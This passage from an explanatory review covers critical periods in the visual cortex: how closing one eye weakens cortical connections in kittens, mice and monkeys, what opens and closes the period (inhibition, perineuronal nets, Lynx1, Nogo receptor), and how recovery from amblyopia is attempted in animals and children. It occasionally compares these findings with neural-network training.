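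Bear, Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this in kittens in *Monocular deprivation induces homosynaptic long-term depression in visual cortex* (1999). Some kittens had one eyelid sewn shut briefly, which leaves the retina spontaneously active. Others had one eye injected with tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve impulses. Cortical responses to the sutured eye fell significantly more than responses to the injected eye.

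So the closed eye's own activity causes much of the damage. *Homosynaptic* in the title means that the weakening happens at the active synapses, and long-term depression is a lasting drop in a synapse's strength. According to *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*, closing an eyelid barely changes the overall activity of the retina's output cells. It replaces signals that follow the scene with random ones. "Deprivation" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because the cortex still receives plenty of input from the closed eye, though that input is uninformative. Gradient descent has a similar property. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so a noisy input changes the weight while an input of zero leaves it unchanged.

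Molecular evidence also favours active weakening. In *Molecular mechanism for loss of visual cortical responsiveness following brief monocular deprivation*, Heynen, Yoon and colleagues found that briefly closing one eye in rats caused the same molecular changes as experimentally induced long-term depression. Afterwards, the usual procedure for inducing long-term depression had less effect, as expected if the closure had already weakened synapses by the same mechanism.

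In mice, responses to the closed eye fall rapidly before responses to the open eye grow, as Smith, Heynen and Bear (2008) describe in *Bidirectional synaptic mechanisms of ocular dominance plasticity in visual cortex*. In their account, the cell's threshold drops after the initial fall, which allows the open eye's synapses to strengthen. If the open eye physically pushed the other out, we would expect it to gain first, or at least at the same time.

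### Where competition falls short

Competition alone does not easily explain what happens in the strips at the edge of the scene, each of which only one eye sees. A deprived eye has no rival there whether the experimenter closes one eye or two, so its cells for that strip should develop equally well in both cases. Sherman reported that the matching part of the LGN had smaller cells and fewer Y-cells after two-eye closure than after one-eye closure. Sherman thought the Y-cells were probably the large cells of the LGN. Wiesel later cited work in which two-eye closure apparently did not shrink LGN cells, which puts the size difference in doubt but does not explain the shortage of Y-cells. Sherman suggested that some patterned light, through either eye, has to start normal development before any competition can take place.

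Recovery is also easier to explain by a rule based on the timing of signals than by competition for space. *Correlated binocular activity guides recovery from monocular deprivation* (2002) reports that kittens recovered substantially after the deprived eye was reopened, but far less if their eyes were misaligned. The deprived eye evidently benefits from signals that agree with those of the other eye. If the two eyes were competing for space, reopening the deprived eye should not help much, because the other eye would already have taken over and the reopened eye would have no advantage.

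Even the increase in responses to the open eye may have little to do with territory lost by the closed eye. *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* reports that after a closure, some cells with little input from the open eye respond more than normal to the closed one, as if they were amplifying their remaining input to keep their activity steady. Mice that lack TNF-alpha, a protein needed for this kind of adjustment, do not show the usual increase in responses to the open eye.

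*Synaptic plasticity onto inhibitory neurons as a mechanism for ocular dominance plasticity* offers an alternative to the sliding threshold. In its model cell, closing an eye at first weakens synapses from both eyes. The modellers then cut the excitation reaching an inhibitory neuron to a third of its original level, which restored the cell's firing rate. The open eye's synapses recovered, while the closed eye's continued to weaken. A shift towards the open eye therefore does not prove the BCM rule, since a quite different mechanism can also produce one. The comparison of suture with silencing is better evidence, but it supports weakening at active synapses and provides little evidence about how the threshold moves.

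All these experiments measure changes in synapses indirectly, through the responses of whole cells. Katya Tsimring and colleagues watched the connections themselves in young mice with both eyes open, as MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in July 2025. They followed 793 spines, tiny bumps on a nerve cell that each carry a synapse, on 14 cells at about days 1, 5 and 10 of the critical period. By day 5, 32% of the original spines had gone, and 24% of the spines then present were new. By day 10, only 40% of the original spines remained. This is a lot of turnover for normal development, so a deficit at this age disturbs a set of connections that the animal is already replacing.

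Spines were more likely to survive if they were often active and if they responded to the same line angle as the whole cell. Spines that responded to both eyes were more active than those that responded to one, and they were more likely to survive. A computer model needed two rules to reproduce this pattern, one favouring spines whose activity matched the cell's and one favouring spines whose activity matched that of neighbouring spines. Agreement between the eyes seems to protect a connection, which fits the squint and recovery experiments.

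Tsimring described the link between activity and survival as "use it or lose it", which sounds like the disuse account that the silencing experiment undermined. The two findings can both be true. Bear and colleagues measured how strongly the cortex responded after a brief treatment of one eye, whereas Tsimring and colleagues counted which spines survived ten days of ordinary vision. A synapse could keep its strength through a short silence but disappear after a longer one. The imaging also shows only that activity correlates with longer survival, since nobody altered the spines' activity. Following the same spines in mice with one eye sutured or silenced would be a more direct test.

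## What opens and closes the critical period in the brain

A rule for how synapses strengthen and weaken can explain why a closed eye loses its connections, but not why the loss is so much greater in a month-old kitten than in an adult cat. Something else must control when the rule takes effect. In mice, the eyes open at about 13 days, the critical period begins about a week later, and vulnerability peaks at around one month. Experimenters can make this period start early, postpone it into adulthood, or open a second one in an adult. In *Factors that Initiate and Terminate Critical Periods*, Hensch calls the mechanisms that start the period "triggers" and those that end it "brakes".

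### Inhibition as the trigger

Inhibitory interneurons are cortical cells that release GABA, a chemical that makes the cells receiving it less likely to fire. Their connections mature later than excitatory connections. *Dark Rearing Alters the Development of GABAergic Transmission in Visual Cortex* (Morales, Choi and Kirkwood, 2002) found that in rats, the total inhibitory input to excitatory cells in the upper layers triples between eye opening and the end of the critical period.

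To test whether this growth matters, Takao Hensch and colleagues used mice that lacked GAD65, one of two enzymes that make GABA. GAD65 is concentrated in nerve endings, so without it the cells release less GABA when they fire. According to the review *From Resilience to Vulnerability*, closing one eye for four days, starting at 25 to 27 days of age, shifts ocular dominance in normal mice but not in these mutants. When the experimenters infused the mutants' visual cortex with a benzodiazepine, a drug that strengthens the effect of GABA, closing an eye did produce a shift. Benzodiazepines also made normal mice vulnerable early, at 15 to 20 days of age.

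The mutants' synapses could still change. *Local GABA Circuit Control of Experience-Dependent Plasticity in Developing Visual Cortex*, the 1998 paper on these mice, reports that losing the enzyme left one standard form of synaptic change intact in isolated tissue. Hensch (2005), in *Critical Period Mechanisms in Developing Visual Cortex*, adds that the drug works in the mutants at any age. Their critical period had apparently not yet started.

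Diazepam (Valium) also starts the process that ends the critical period. Iwai, Fagiolini and colleagues (2003), in *Rapid critical period induction by tonic inhibition in visual cortex*, found that two days of the drug were enough to make the mutants fully plastic, even if the treatment ended before the experimenters closed the eye. If they waited too long after the treatment to close it, the plasticity disappeared. In normal mice, two days of diazepam just after eye opening made the critical period close early.

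Neuroscience News describes one theory of how inhibition may help cells in the visual cortex change. Most activity in the very young visual cortex is spontaneous and would continue behind a closed eyelid, so closing an eye would make little difference. According to the theory, maturing inhibition suppresses spontaneous activity more than activity driven by vision, so the difference between an open and a closed eye begins to matter. As the theory predicts, diazepam lowered the ratio of spontaneous to visual activity in mice without GAD65.

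Another explanation is that inhibition has to be strong enough for closing an eye to reduce it. *Synaptic plasticity onto inhibitory neurons as a mechanism for ocular dominance plasticity* cites experiments in which one day of closure during the critical period made a class of inhibitory cells fire less and excitatory cells fire more. Drugs that kept inhibition high prevented the shift in ocular dominance. In adults, closure did not reduce inhibition, but it did produce a shift when a drug reduced inhibition. So more inhibition can either allow or prevent a shift, depending on when it comes and how much there already is.

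### The parvalbumin cells

The inhibitory cells in those experiments contain parvalbumin, a calcium-binding protein that researchers use to identify them. Many are large basket cells, which form synapses around the bodies of other cells and so can strongly influence whether those cells fire. In cats, the fibres of a single basket cell can span several ocular dominance columns, so Hensch thinks these cells are well placed to compare input from the two eyes.

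The receptors that diazepam acts on provide better evidence that these cells matter. GABA receptors contain one of several versions of a component called the alpha subunit, and synapses from large basket cells use the alpha-1 version. Experimenters bred separate lines of mice, each with a mutation that made one version insensitive to diazepam. The drug could still open the critical period early in every line except the one with the alpha-1 mutation. Mice in that line entered their critical period at the usual age because their receptors still responded to GABA.

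This shows which receptors the drug needs to open the period early, but other inhibitory cells may also be able to open it. Human evidence is limited to correlations. In postmortem samples of visual cortex, GAD65 and the alpha-1 subunit took several years to reach mature levels, roughly as long as children remain vulnerable to amblyopia.

### A second period from transplanted cells

If inhibitory cells open the critical period when they reach a certain age, transplanting young ones into an older brain should open another. Derek Southwell, Sunil Gandhi and colleagues tested this in *Cortical plasticity induced by inhibitory neuron transplantation* (2010). They took immature cells from the medial ganglionic eminence, a part of the embryonic brain that produces many of the cortex's inhibitory cells, and injected them into the visual cortex of young mice. Later they closed one of each mouse's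 eyes for four days. According to UCSF's *New period of brain "plasticity" created with transplanted embryonic cells* (2010), the closure shifted ocular dominance when the transplanted cells were 33 to 39 days old but had little effect when they were 17 or 43 days old. A mouse's own inhibitory cells are about 33 to 39 days old during the normal critical period.

These hosts had only recently passed their own critical period, and mice keep a weaker form of plasticity until they are about 90 days old, so the transplants might only have amplified this remaining plasticity. Davis, Figueroa Velez and colleagues (2015), in *Inhibitory Neuron Transplantation into Adult Visual Cortex Creates a New Critical Period*, therefore used older hosts, most of them about 65 days old at transplantation and 100 days old at testing. They measured ocular dominance before and after closing the opposite eye for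 four days, using an index that runs from 1 (only the opposite eye drives the cortex) to −1 (only the same-side eye does). A fall in the index therefore means a shift towards the open eye.

| Mice | Number | Average fall in index |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in the critical period | 6 | 0.17 |
| Untreated adults | 7 | 0.00 |
| Adults, 33–35 days after transplant | 9 | 0.15 |
| Adults, 58–81 days after transplant | 8 | 0.02 |
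| Adults given dead cells | 4 | 0.01 |
| Adults given cells from the caudal ganglionic eminence | 5 | 0.01 |
| Adults given cells from the lateral ganglionic eminence | 5 | 0.01 |

The groups are small, but the controls are good. The dead cells rule out the surgery as the cause, and the cells from neighbouring embryonic regions show that young tissue alone is not enough. The shift also matched the form seen in the critical period, as responses to the closed eye fell by 23% while responses to the open eye did not change. In young adult mice without a transplant, closing one eye instead slowly strengthens responses to the open eye.

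Other mice in the study had one eye closed from about 18 to 32 days of age. To measure their sight, Davis and colleagues trained them to swim towards a striped pattern that marked a hidden platform. With the deprived eye, untreated mice could detect stripes as fine as 0.33 cycles (pairs of light and dark bars) per degree of vision on average, compared with 0.47 for five mice with transplants and 0.46 for mice with normal eyesight.

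Davis and colleagues concluded that inhibitory cells contain the timer for the critical period. Extra inhibition alone could not easily explain the transplants' effect, because diazepam, which strengthens inhibition, does not restore plasticity in adults. The mice with the most transplanted parvalbumin cells also did not show the largest shifts in ocular dominance. Rakela, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Integration of Transplanted Interneurons Over a New Period of Ocular Dominance Plasticity* that transplanted cells containing either parvalbumin or another marker, somatostatin, can open a new period.

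Gandhi's laboratory later found that the transplanted cells work by changing the host's own cells. Zheng, Salinas and colleagues (2021) found in *Host interneurons mediate plasticity reactivated by embryonic inhibitory cell transplantation* that closing one eye for a day roughly halved the response of parvalbumin cells to that eye in young mice. They expected the same drop in transplanted parvalbumin cells but found no significant change. They compared only eight responsive cells before closure with five after, so they could easily have missed an effect. The host's parvalbumin cells, however, responded less after closure, as they do in young mice.

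Zheng and colleagues then interfered with each set of cells separately. Silencing the transplanted parvalbumin cells while one eye was closed did not stop ocular dominance from shifting. Deleting ErbB4, a receptor through which a growth signal reaches parvalbumin cells, stopped the shift when it was deleted from the host's cells but not when it was deleted from the transplanted cells. The transplanted cells may still determine the timing of the critical period, even though the host's cells carry out the shift.

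Michael Stryker, whose laboratory helped develop the transplants, agreed in an interview that the new cells alter the host's circuits, but added that they must be able to release their main transmitter, GABA (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025, *Exploring how neural activity shapes brain development*). Both findings can be true if the cells need GABA to prepare the host's circuits but not during the closure itself. Stryker said that researchers had not yet found a drug with the same effect.

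### The brakes

As the critical period ends, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net condenses around many cortical cells, especially parvalbumin cells. The nets have holes where synapses reach the cell. Their main components, chondroitin sulphate proteoglycans, also prevent nerve fibres from sprouting, for example after an injury. Berardi, Pizzorusso and Maffei (2004), in *Extracellular Matrix and Visual Cortical Plasticity*, write that the nets are completed after the critical period ends.

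In *Reactivation of ocular dominance plasticity in the adult visual cortex* (2002), Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues tested whether this material limits plasticity in adults. They treated the visual cortex of adult rats with chondroitinase ABC, an enzyme that breaks down the proteoglycans, and closed one eye. Ocular dominance shifted towards the open eye, which does not normally happen in adults. The experiment shows that the mature material between cells limits plasticity, but the effect may not be due to the nets alone, because the enzyme also digests proteoglycans outside them.

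How the material does this is unclear. Berardi and colleagues suggest that it may stop the spines that carry synapses from moving and retracting. In young mice, but not in adults, briefly closing an eye increases the activity of tPA, an enzyme that loosens the surroundings of synapses. Mice without tPA show no ocular dominance shift unless experimenters supply it during the closure. Hensch favours an explanation based on inhibition, because disrupting the nets weakens the inhibition that reaches cell bodies.

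Lynx1, a protein that becomes more abundant as the critical period closes, binds to receptors for acetylcholine and makes them less responsive. The brain releases acetylcholine during arousal and attention. In 2010 Hirofumi Morishita and colleagues closed one eye in adult mice that lacked the gene for Lynx1. This shifted the mice's ocular dominance, but it had little effect in normal adults.

Myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, carries proteins that stop fibres from growing, and some of these act through a protein called the Nogo receptor. Aaron McGee and colleagues reported in 2005 that mice without this receptor had a normal critical period except that it did not close. Closing one eye at 45 or even 120 days of age still shifted ocular dominance as it does in juveniles. The mice's inhibitory circuits had apparently opened the period on time, which suggests that the mechanisms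 that open it are at least partly separate from those that close it.

Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, help maintain these brakes. Some make myelin, and others, called astrocytes, release proteins that affect synapses and the material around them. In 2021 Jérôme Ribot and colleagues reported that maturing astrocytes help close the mouse's critical period, and that transplanting immature astrocytes reopens it in adults. Researchers at the Salk Institute have since found that astrocytes release a protein called CCN1, which makes inhibitory circuits mature. Closing an eye had less effect in young mice that made too much CCN1, and binocular circuits became less stable in adults that lacked it.

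NEI (2024), a report on a US National Eye Institute workshop, describes another astrocyte protein, neurocan, which enzymes cut in two after its release. One fragment joins the perineuronal nets. The other may help inhibitory synapses form, particularly those of somatostatin cells. Participants discussed adding this second fragment to the adult cortex to restore plasticity, but the report describes no experiment that tested this.

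### Experience sets the clock too

Keeping an animal in the dark delays the end of the critical period. Cynader and Mitchell (1980), in *Prolonged sensitivity to monocular deprivation in dark-reared cats*, concluded that cats with no visual experience stay vulnerable to closing one eye, whatever their age. Tropea, Van Wart and Sur (2008), in *Molecular mechanisms of experience-dependent plasticity in visual cortex*, note, however, that cells in the visual cortex of dark-reared animals remain immature, with broad preferences for line angle and poor acuity.

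Darkness appears to act through the same mechanisms as the other treatments, since it weakens inhibition and delays the formation of perineuronal nets. When Iwai and colleagues gave mice diazepam for two days in complete darkness, the critical period closed. Two days of light without the drug did not close it. Vision therefore normally moves the critical period toward its close, at least partly by strengthening inhibition, but a drug can do this without vision.

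Researchers still disagree about how neural activity changes the wiring during the critical period. *Rethinking how neural activity sculpts critical periods*, an essay in The Transmitter, reports that the number of synapses in the visual cortex rises during the critical period in mice but falls in primates. If so, activity may mainly guide which synapses form in mice and which disappear in primates. Most of the evidence about triggers and brakes comes from rodents, so the details may not apply to monkeys or children.

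Stryker told Cashin-Garbutt that the competition between the eyes may be a by-product of processes that are not themselves competitive. These include the weakening of the closed eye's input, the later amplification of what remains, and a repair process. If the closed eye reopens in time, a growth factor called BDNF restores its connections, and the amplification subsides.

### A brain mechanism or a general solution

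These experiments are strong evidence that the critical period has a cause specific to brains, because directly changing the suspected cause shifts the period. Dissolving the material between cells in an adult rat's visual cortex makes the cortex vulnerable again to the closure of one eye. This should not happen if the cortex resisted change merely because it had finished learning, since the rat has already had months of normal vision. An ordinary image network has no GABA, perineuronal nets or glia, so any critical period it has must have a different cause.

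One reply is that the molecules implement a solution to a problem any learner faces, which is how to change quickly when it knows little but protect what it has learned once that is useful. Some evidence suggests that closing the period protects vision. *Closing the Critical Period Is Required for the Maturation of Binocular Integration* describes mice in which a drug had prolonged the period. At 35 days old, the line angles their cells preferred through each eye did not match properly. Diazepam ended the extra plasticity and restored the match. However, both drugs also changed the balance between excitation and inhibition, so the longer period may not have caused the mismatch. The delay in dark-reared animals also fits this reply, since an animal that has seen nothing has little learning to protect.

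The diazepam experiment in the dark is harder to reconcile with the idea that the critical period closes to protect what the animal has learned. The period closed before the mice had learned anything from vision, so closure does not depend on having something to protect. In this respect it resembles an engineer's learning-rate schedule, which runs the same way whether the network trains on photographs or white noise. The brakes also do not prevent all later change, since silencing an eye can bring about recovery in some adult animals without first removing the nets.

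## Recovery after the critical period

Reopening a kitten's eye after three months of closure gives the cortex patterned input from both eyes again, but very little of the lost sight returns. Wiesel and Hubel showed this in 1965 by closing one eye in six kittens and both eyes in a seventh for the first three months of life, then allowing 3 to 18 months for recovery.

In two of the six kittens, the experimenters reopened the closed eye and left the other open. The first showed no sign of seeing through the reopened eye for two or three weeks. After three months it could sometimes follow a large object for several seconds, but it still walked into chair legs. When the experimenters covered its good eye and put the kitten on a chair, it slid down, feeling its way with its forepaws. When they uncovered the eye, it jumped straight to the floor. The second kitten had both eyes open for 18 months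 but hardly improved after the first three or four.

The other four kittens did just as badly, even though Wiesel and Hubel sewed the good eye shut when they opened the deprived one. This procedure, called reverse suture, tested whether the kittens were neglecting the weak eye because they had a better one to use. One of the four had led a group of about a dozen animals before the reversal, and it was still timid 18 months later.

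In one cat, three months after the reversal, 45 of 54 cortical cells still responded only to the eye that had been open first. The other nine responded to the eye closed first, but only one did so normally. A second cat had 14 months to recover, and its 72 recorded cells showed much the same imbalance. In both cats, the LGN cells serving the eye closed first were still small.

The second closure did surprisingly little harm to the cortex. In the first cat, the eye that had been open first had been shut for three months when the recordings were made, and its LGN cells had shrunk, yet it still drove most of the cortical cells. By contrast, if one eye is closed after both have had several months of normal vision, it stops driving many cortical cells. Competition would explain the difference, because in the first cat the other eye could not compete effectively.

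The kitten that had both eyes closed later had one reopened for 14 months. Only 10% of its cells were unresponsive, compared with 27% in kittens examined immediately after the same closure, but 60% responded abnormally, compared with 32% in those kittens. Some connections had apparently re-formed in a distorted way.

Wiesel and Hubel suggested that either connections cannot re-form properly once lost, or the cats had become too old for their cortex to change. They saw no easy way to tell which was right, because they thought the damage took a month or two of eye closure to produce, and by then the flexible period might be almost over.

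### Reversing the closure earlier

That obstacle disappeared once it became clear that a few days of closure at the right age were enough to cause the damage. Experimenters could then try to reverse it while the animal was still young. Wiesel described three monkeys whose first eye closure began within a week of birth and was reversed at different ages.

| Age at reversal | Length of second closure | Cortical cells afterwards | Layer 4 input from the eye closed first |
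|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | About 8 months | Nearly all respond only to the eye closed first | Wider than normal in the lower part, shrunken in the upper part |
| 6 weeks | 4½ months | Nearly all respond only to the eye closed first | About normal in the lower part, shrunken in the upper part |
| 1 year | 2½ years | Nearly all respond only to the eye open first | Shrunken |

The two early reversals show that lost connections can re-form, so the first interpretation cannot be right in its strict form. Age alone is not a full explanation either, because a monkey whose eye was first closed at one year still showed a moderate shift in its cortical cells, while a reversal at the same age had no effect. Wiesel concluded that connections are harder to repair after they have changed once. Each result comes from a single monkey, though the contrast is large. The late reversal may have failed because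 the eye closed first drove so few cells by then that its remaining synapses had little chance to strengthen.

The time limit for recovery also varies within the cortex. The upper and lower parts of layer 4 receive fibres from different types of LGN cell, and the upper part failed to recover even when the reversal came at three weeks. When it came at six weeks, the eye closed first regained no more than its normal territory in the lower part, although it came to dominate nearly all the cells outside layer 4. Wiesel took this to mean that connections within the cortex stay changeable for longer than the incoming fibres do.

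Sight can recover further than one would expect from these recordings. The monkey that had one eye shut for only nine days, from day 21, at first seemed blind in that eye. Over four years with both eyes open, the eye's acuity rose to between 20/80 and 20/100, compared with 20/40 in the other eye. (An eye with 20/80 vision sees at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 80.) The eye still drove few cortical cells, so a small share of the cortex can support useful vision.

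Reverse suture gives the weak eye a period without competition, but it also stops the two eyes from working together. That is a drawback, because kittens recover far less after a closure if the signals from their two eyes do not match. Kind and colleagues showed this with a misalignment experiment in *Correlated binocular activity guides recovery from monocular deprivation*. A misaligned eye still sees patterns, so the result is evidence against some researchers' earlier suggestion that only the reopened eye's level of activity matters.

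### Silencing the stronger eye

Doctors have occasionally seen adults with amblyopia regain sight in the weak eye after losing the good one to injury or disease. The good eye may have been suppressing signals from the weak eye, in which case the improvement should last only while the good eye sends no signals. Alternatively, the loss of input from the good eye may allow the weak eye's synapses to grow stronger, in which case the improvement should remain if the good eye recovers.

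Ming-fai Fong, Kevin Duffy and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* (2021). They silenced one eye for about two days by injecting it with tetrodotoxin, the nerve poison used in the earlier silencing experiments. In mice with normal vision, silencing the dominant eye immediately increased the cortex's response to the other eye, which fits a release from suppression. The increase faded over the following week but did not disappear completely, so some strengthening had probably occurred as well.

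The main experiment used mice that had one eye closed from 26 to 47 days of age. An electrode in layer 4 recorded the voltage response to a flickering striped pattern. When the deprived eye was reopened, its response was about half the normal size. Some mice then received a single injection of tetrodotoxin in the fellow eye, and others received salt water. After a week, the deprived eye's responses in the tetrodotoxin group had risen to about the level of mice that had never been deprived. They remained at that level three weeks later, long after the fellow eye had recovered. Responses stayed low in the salt-water group.

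Fong and colleagues also compared silencing with a week of reverse suture. Both treatments strengthened responses to the deprived eye at first, but the gains from reverse suture had disappeared by the fourth week. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the experiment was based on lead researcher Mark Bear's suspicion that patching fails in adults because the retina stays active behind the patch, as it does behind a closed lid.

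Silencing the fellow eye could help by lowering a cortical cell's sliding threshold, as the BCM rule predicts, so that the deprived eye's weak signals can exceed it. Silencing may also reduce inhibition or make cells more excitable, and either change could have the same result. The experiment shows that the improvement lasts, but not which of these mechanisms causes it.

Four cats gave similar results. The experimenters closed one eye from 30 to 51 days of age, then silenced the fellow eye with four or five injections over eight to ten days. Scalp recordings showed that the cortex favoured the fellow eye before treatment but responded about equally to both eyes afterwards, and this lasted for weeks. In the three cats whose brains the team examined, LGN cells serving the deprived eye had reached normal size. In the 1965 experiments, such cells had shown no recovery even after more than a year,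 but those cats had been deprived for three months instead of three weeks. The treated cats' behaviour looked normal, though nobody measured their acuity.

The cats were not strictly past the critical period, because they were seven to nine weeks old when treatment began, and closing an eye can still damage the cortex at that age. However, the period when reverse suture could repair the damage had largely ended. The result is still important because it shows that the failure of one treatment does not mean that the connections cannot change.

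### What counts as an adult mouse

The mice in these experiments were not fully mature either. Results on "adult" plasticity had long seemed contradictory. In *Age-Dependent Ocular Dominance Plasticity in Adult Mice*, Lehmann and Löwel (2008) suspected that laboratories were calling animals of very different ages "adult". They closed the right eye in mice of four age groups and imaged the cortex to measure the balance between the eyes. As in the transplant experiments, a fall in the index means a shift towards the open eye.

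| Age at closure (days) | No closure | After 4 days | After 7 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–26 | 0.18 | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |
| 90–100 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.09 | not tested |
| 109–158 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.20 | not tested |
| 208–230 | 0.22 | not tested | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Only the falls to 0.00 and 0.09 were statistically significant. Plasticity in mice therefore seems to peak at about four weeks. At around three months it is weaker and requires longer closures, and after about 110 days this method could not detect any. Most groups had around ten mice, so the experiments could have missed a small remaining effect in the older animals.

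During a week with one eye closed, mice in every age group became better at following fine stripes with the open eye, including seven-month-olds, whose ocular dominance no longer shifted. The finest stripes that these oldest mice could follow went from about 0.39 to 0.50 cycles per degree, and younger mice improved slightly more. Whether the oldest mice had lost plasticity therefore depends on whether the term refers to the balance between the eyes or to what the animal can do.

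Less drastic treatments can help some amblyopic animals. *Environmental Enrichment Enhances Visual Function in Adult Amblyopia* (2026) describes mice that had one eye sewn shut from three weeks of age until adulthood. After 30 days in enriched cages, the brain's electrical response to the deprived eye was significantly larger than in mice from standard cages and approached the response to the other eye. This electrical measure does not establish how much detail the mice could see.

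Complete darkness followed by normal light has helped mice, rats and cats recover from monocular deprivation. Fong and colleagues note that the darkness must last at least ten days and that even a brief exposure to light can spoil the treatment. Duffy, Bear and colleagues (2023) write in *Human deprivation amblyopia* that the treatment has also failed in older cats.

### Silencing the weak eye itself

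Bear's laboratory later found that silencing the weak eye can work too. MIT News' *MIT study shows how vision can be rebooted in adults with amblyopia* describes the experiments, which Madison Echavarri-Leet and colleagues published in November 2025. The experiments followed up the laboratory's 2008 observation that when a retina falls silent, the LGN cells it normally drives begin to fire in synchronised bursts. Cells in the visual system fire in much the same way before birth, when the first connections are forming.

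The new experiments showed that silencing one retina causes bursts in LGN cells serving either eye. These bursts depend on a particular calcium channel, so the team bred mice whose LGN cells lacked it. Silencing the fellow eye no longer helped these mice recover from a long closure of the other eye. The Ophthalmologist reports that the cells still responded normally to visual stimuli and transmitted signals normally to the cortex. This is good evidence that the bursts are necessary for recovery, because losing the channel apparently did not make the pathway unresponsive.

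If bursts occur on both sides whichever eye is silent, silencing the good eye should be unnecessary. The team tested this by injecting the toxin into the amblyopic eye of some mice, which silenced its retina for two days. A week later, the balance between the eyes was indistinguishable from that of normally reared mice. A quiet cortex alone does not easily explain this result, because the good eye was still driving the cortex throughout. The bursts could explain recovery after silencing either eye, although it is not yet clear how they strengthen the amblyopic eye's connections.

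A treatment that leaves the good eye working would be much more acceptable to patients. But the weak-eye result comes only from mice, and the measure was a ratio of the cortex's responses to the two eyes. That ratio can even out because responses to the weak eye rise or because responses to the strong eye fall, so tests of eyesight would be a useful check. Bear told MIT News that it was "extremely important" to confirm the results in species whose visual systems are closer to ours.

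### How long treatment works in people

Duffy and colleagues put the usual age limit for treating amblyopia at about seven years but argue that it does not apply to deprivation amblyopia, which accounts for only 3 to 4% of cases. Before the 1980s, doctors expected so little from treating a baby born with a cataract in one eye that some advised against it. The kitten and monkey experiments encouraged doctors to try operating much earlier.

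| Cause of amblyopia | When treatment has the best chance |
|---|---|
| Cataract in one eye from birth | Surgery, optical correction and patching before 6 weeks; results much worse after about 4 months |
| Squint or a difference in focus | Patching before about 7 or 8 years; largely ineffective if it starts after 10 |

Children who had a cataract removed before about four months of age could reach better acuity than doctors had thought possible, provided they also wore a corrective contact lens and a patch over the other eye. Those who had surgery later had acuity ranging from about 20/160 to seeing only hand movement. Even with excellent care, the average acuity in a large trial of infants sponsored by the US National Eye Institute was 20/160.

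These figures do not distinguish between the two explanations from 1965. A child who has surgery later has also been deprived for longer, so a poor result could come from the child's age at surgery or from the extra months of damage. The kitten experiments had the same problem until researchers kept the length of closure constant, but doctors cannot leave a baby's cataract in place to create the same control.

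Success can also be temporary. Studies cited by Fong and colleagues found that, within a year of finishing patching, about a quarter of children lose some of the vision they had gained in the amblyopic eye. This resembles the relapse that Fong and colleagues saw in mice after reverse suture, although the children were younger relative to their own critical period. A trial that measured acuity only at the end of treatment would not detect this loss.

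Newer treatments are designed to make the eyes work together, for example by showing a film or game with higher contrast to the weaker eye. Some children and adults with a squint or a difference in focus between the eyes have improved. But Duffy and colleagues report that a review by the American Academy of Ophthalmology found no evidence to support replacing patches with such treatments. Children with deprivation amblyopia from a cataract improved modestly or not at all.

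### Adults who regain or gain sight

Some adults with amblyopia improve after losing the good eye, but this is uncommon. Fong and colleagues cite a recovery rate of about 10% for people who lose the eye after the age of 11, far below the success rate in their animals. They suggest that the fellow eye may assist recovery when its activity returns, because its signals begin to coincide with the weak eye's, and that a person who has permanently lost the eye never gets this help. The comparison is also uneven because the animals received treatment within weeks of the deprivation, while many patients had been amblyopic for years.

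People who gain sight after being blind from early life pose a different problem, because other senses may have taken over parts of their visual cortex. At the workshop described by NEI, Ione Fine reported on two such people. In people blind from early life, a region that normally analyses moving images comes to analyse moving sounds. After these two gained sight, the region still responded to moving sounds as well as moving images. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, and activity in a brain scan does not establish how well someone can see movement.

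Covering an adult's eye for a short time strengthens that eye, which is the opposite of the effect of early deprivation. In *The shift in ocular dominance from short-term monocular deprivation*, Min, Baldwin and colleagues (2018) patched one eye of adults with normal vision for between 15 minutes and five hours. They then showed each eye a slightly different striped pattern and estimated each eye's contribution from the combined image that people perceived. After 15 or 30 minutes of patching, the peak shift toward the patched eye was equivalent to a 19% difference in contrast between the eyes.

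Patching an adult's eye for 20 times as long increased the effect by only about 25%, and the effect was gone within 96 minutes whatever the duration. The groups were small, with eight people at most durations and four at the longest, so the study could not rule out a modest influence of duration. In young animals, by contrast, closing an eye for longer does more damage, and the damage takes longer to reverse. Min and colleagues think the adult effect comes from a mechanism that keeps the two eyes in balance by turning up the weaker signal. The effect is therefore poor evidence that the childhood form of plasticity survives in adults.

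The effect may still be useful. Min and colleagues cite work in which it was larger and lasted longer in adults with amblyopia. Duffy and colleagues mention later studies in which patching the amblyopic eye led to lasting improvement, but they knew of no test in people with deprivation amblyopia.

### What "permanent" means

The damage from early deprivation is permanent in the sense that ordinary viewing does not repair it, even over years and even if only the weak eye is open. The connections may still be able to recover, just as a network that stays impaired under one training schedule might improve under another. The silencing experiments show that mice and cats retain some of this capacity at ages when reverse suture no longer brings lasting benefit.

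The cats that recovered had been deprived for three weeks, so the experiments do not show that silencing an eye would have helped the 1965 cats, which had lost three months of vision. Testing this would require longer closures and older animals.

Researchers have not yet shown that silencing either eye treats amblyopia in people. They also have not shown this for transplanting inhibitory cells or dissolving perineuronal nets, both of which reopen plasticity in rodents. Several drugs, including fluoxetine, citalopram, levodopa and donepezil, reached human trials because they seemed likely to restore plasticity, but Fong and colleagues found no meaningful clinical benefit in any of those studies. The rodent results may not apply to people, partly because a mouse's primary visual cortex has about 0.5% of the area of a human's and a mouse sees far less detail.

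Monkeys would be a better guide. In 2023, Duffy and colleagues listed testing recovery from deprivation amblyopia in monkeys as future work. Live Science's *Injecting anesthetic into a 'lazy eye' may correct it, early study suggests* later cited the amblyopia researcher Dennis Levi, who pointed to results in monkeys similar to those from silencing the good eye in mice and cats.

Safety is a particular concern if the injection goes into a person's only good eye. Duffy and colleagues gave one monkey four weekly injections. A week after the last one, its brain's responses to the eye were back to normal and scans showed no damage to the retina. Cells further along the pathway may still change for a time. *Loss and recovery of neurofilament in the cat lateral geniculate nucleus* (De Paola, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of neurofilament, a protein that forms part of a nerve cell's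 internal scaffolding, after an eye was silenced, followed by recovery.

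## Training a network on blurred images first

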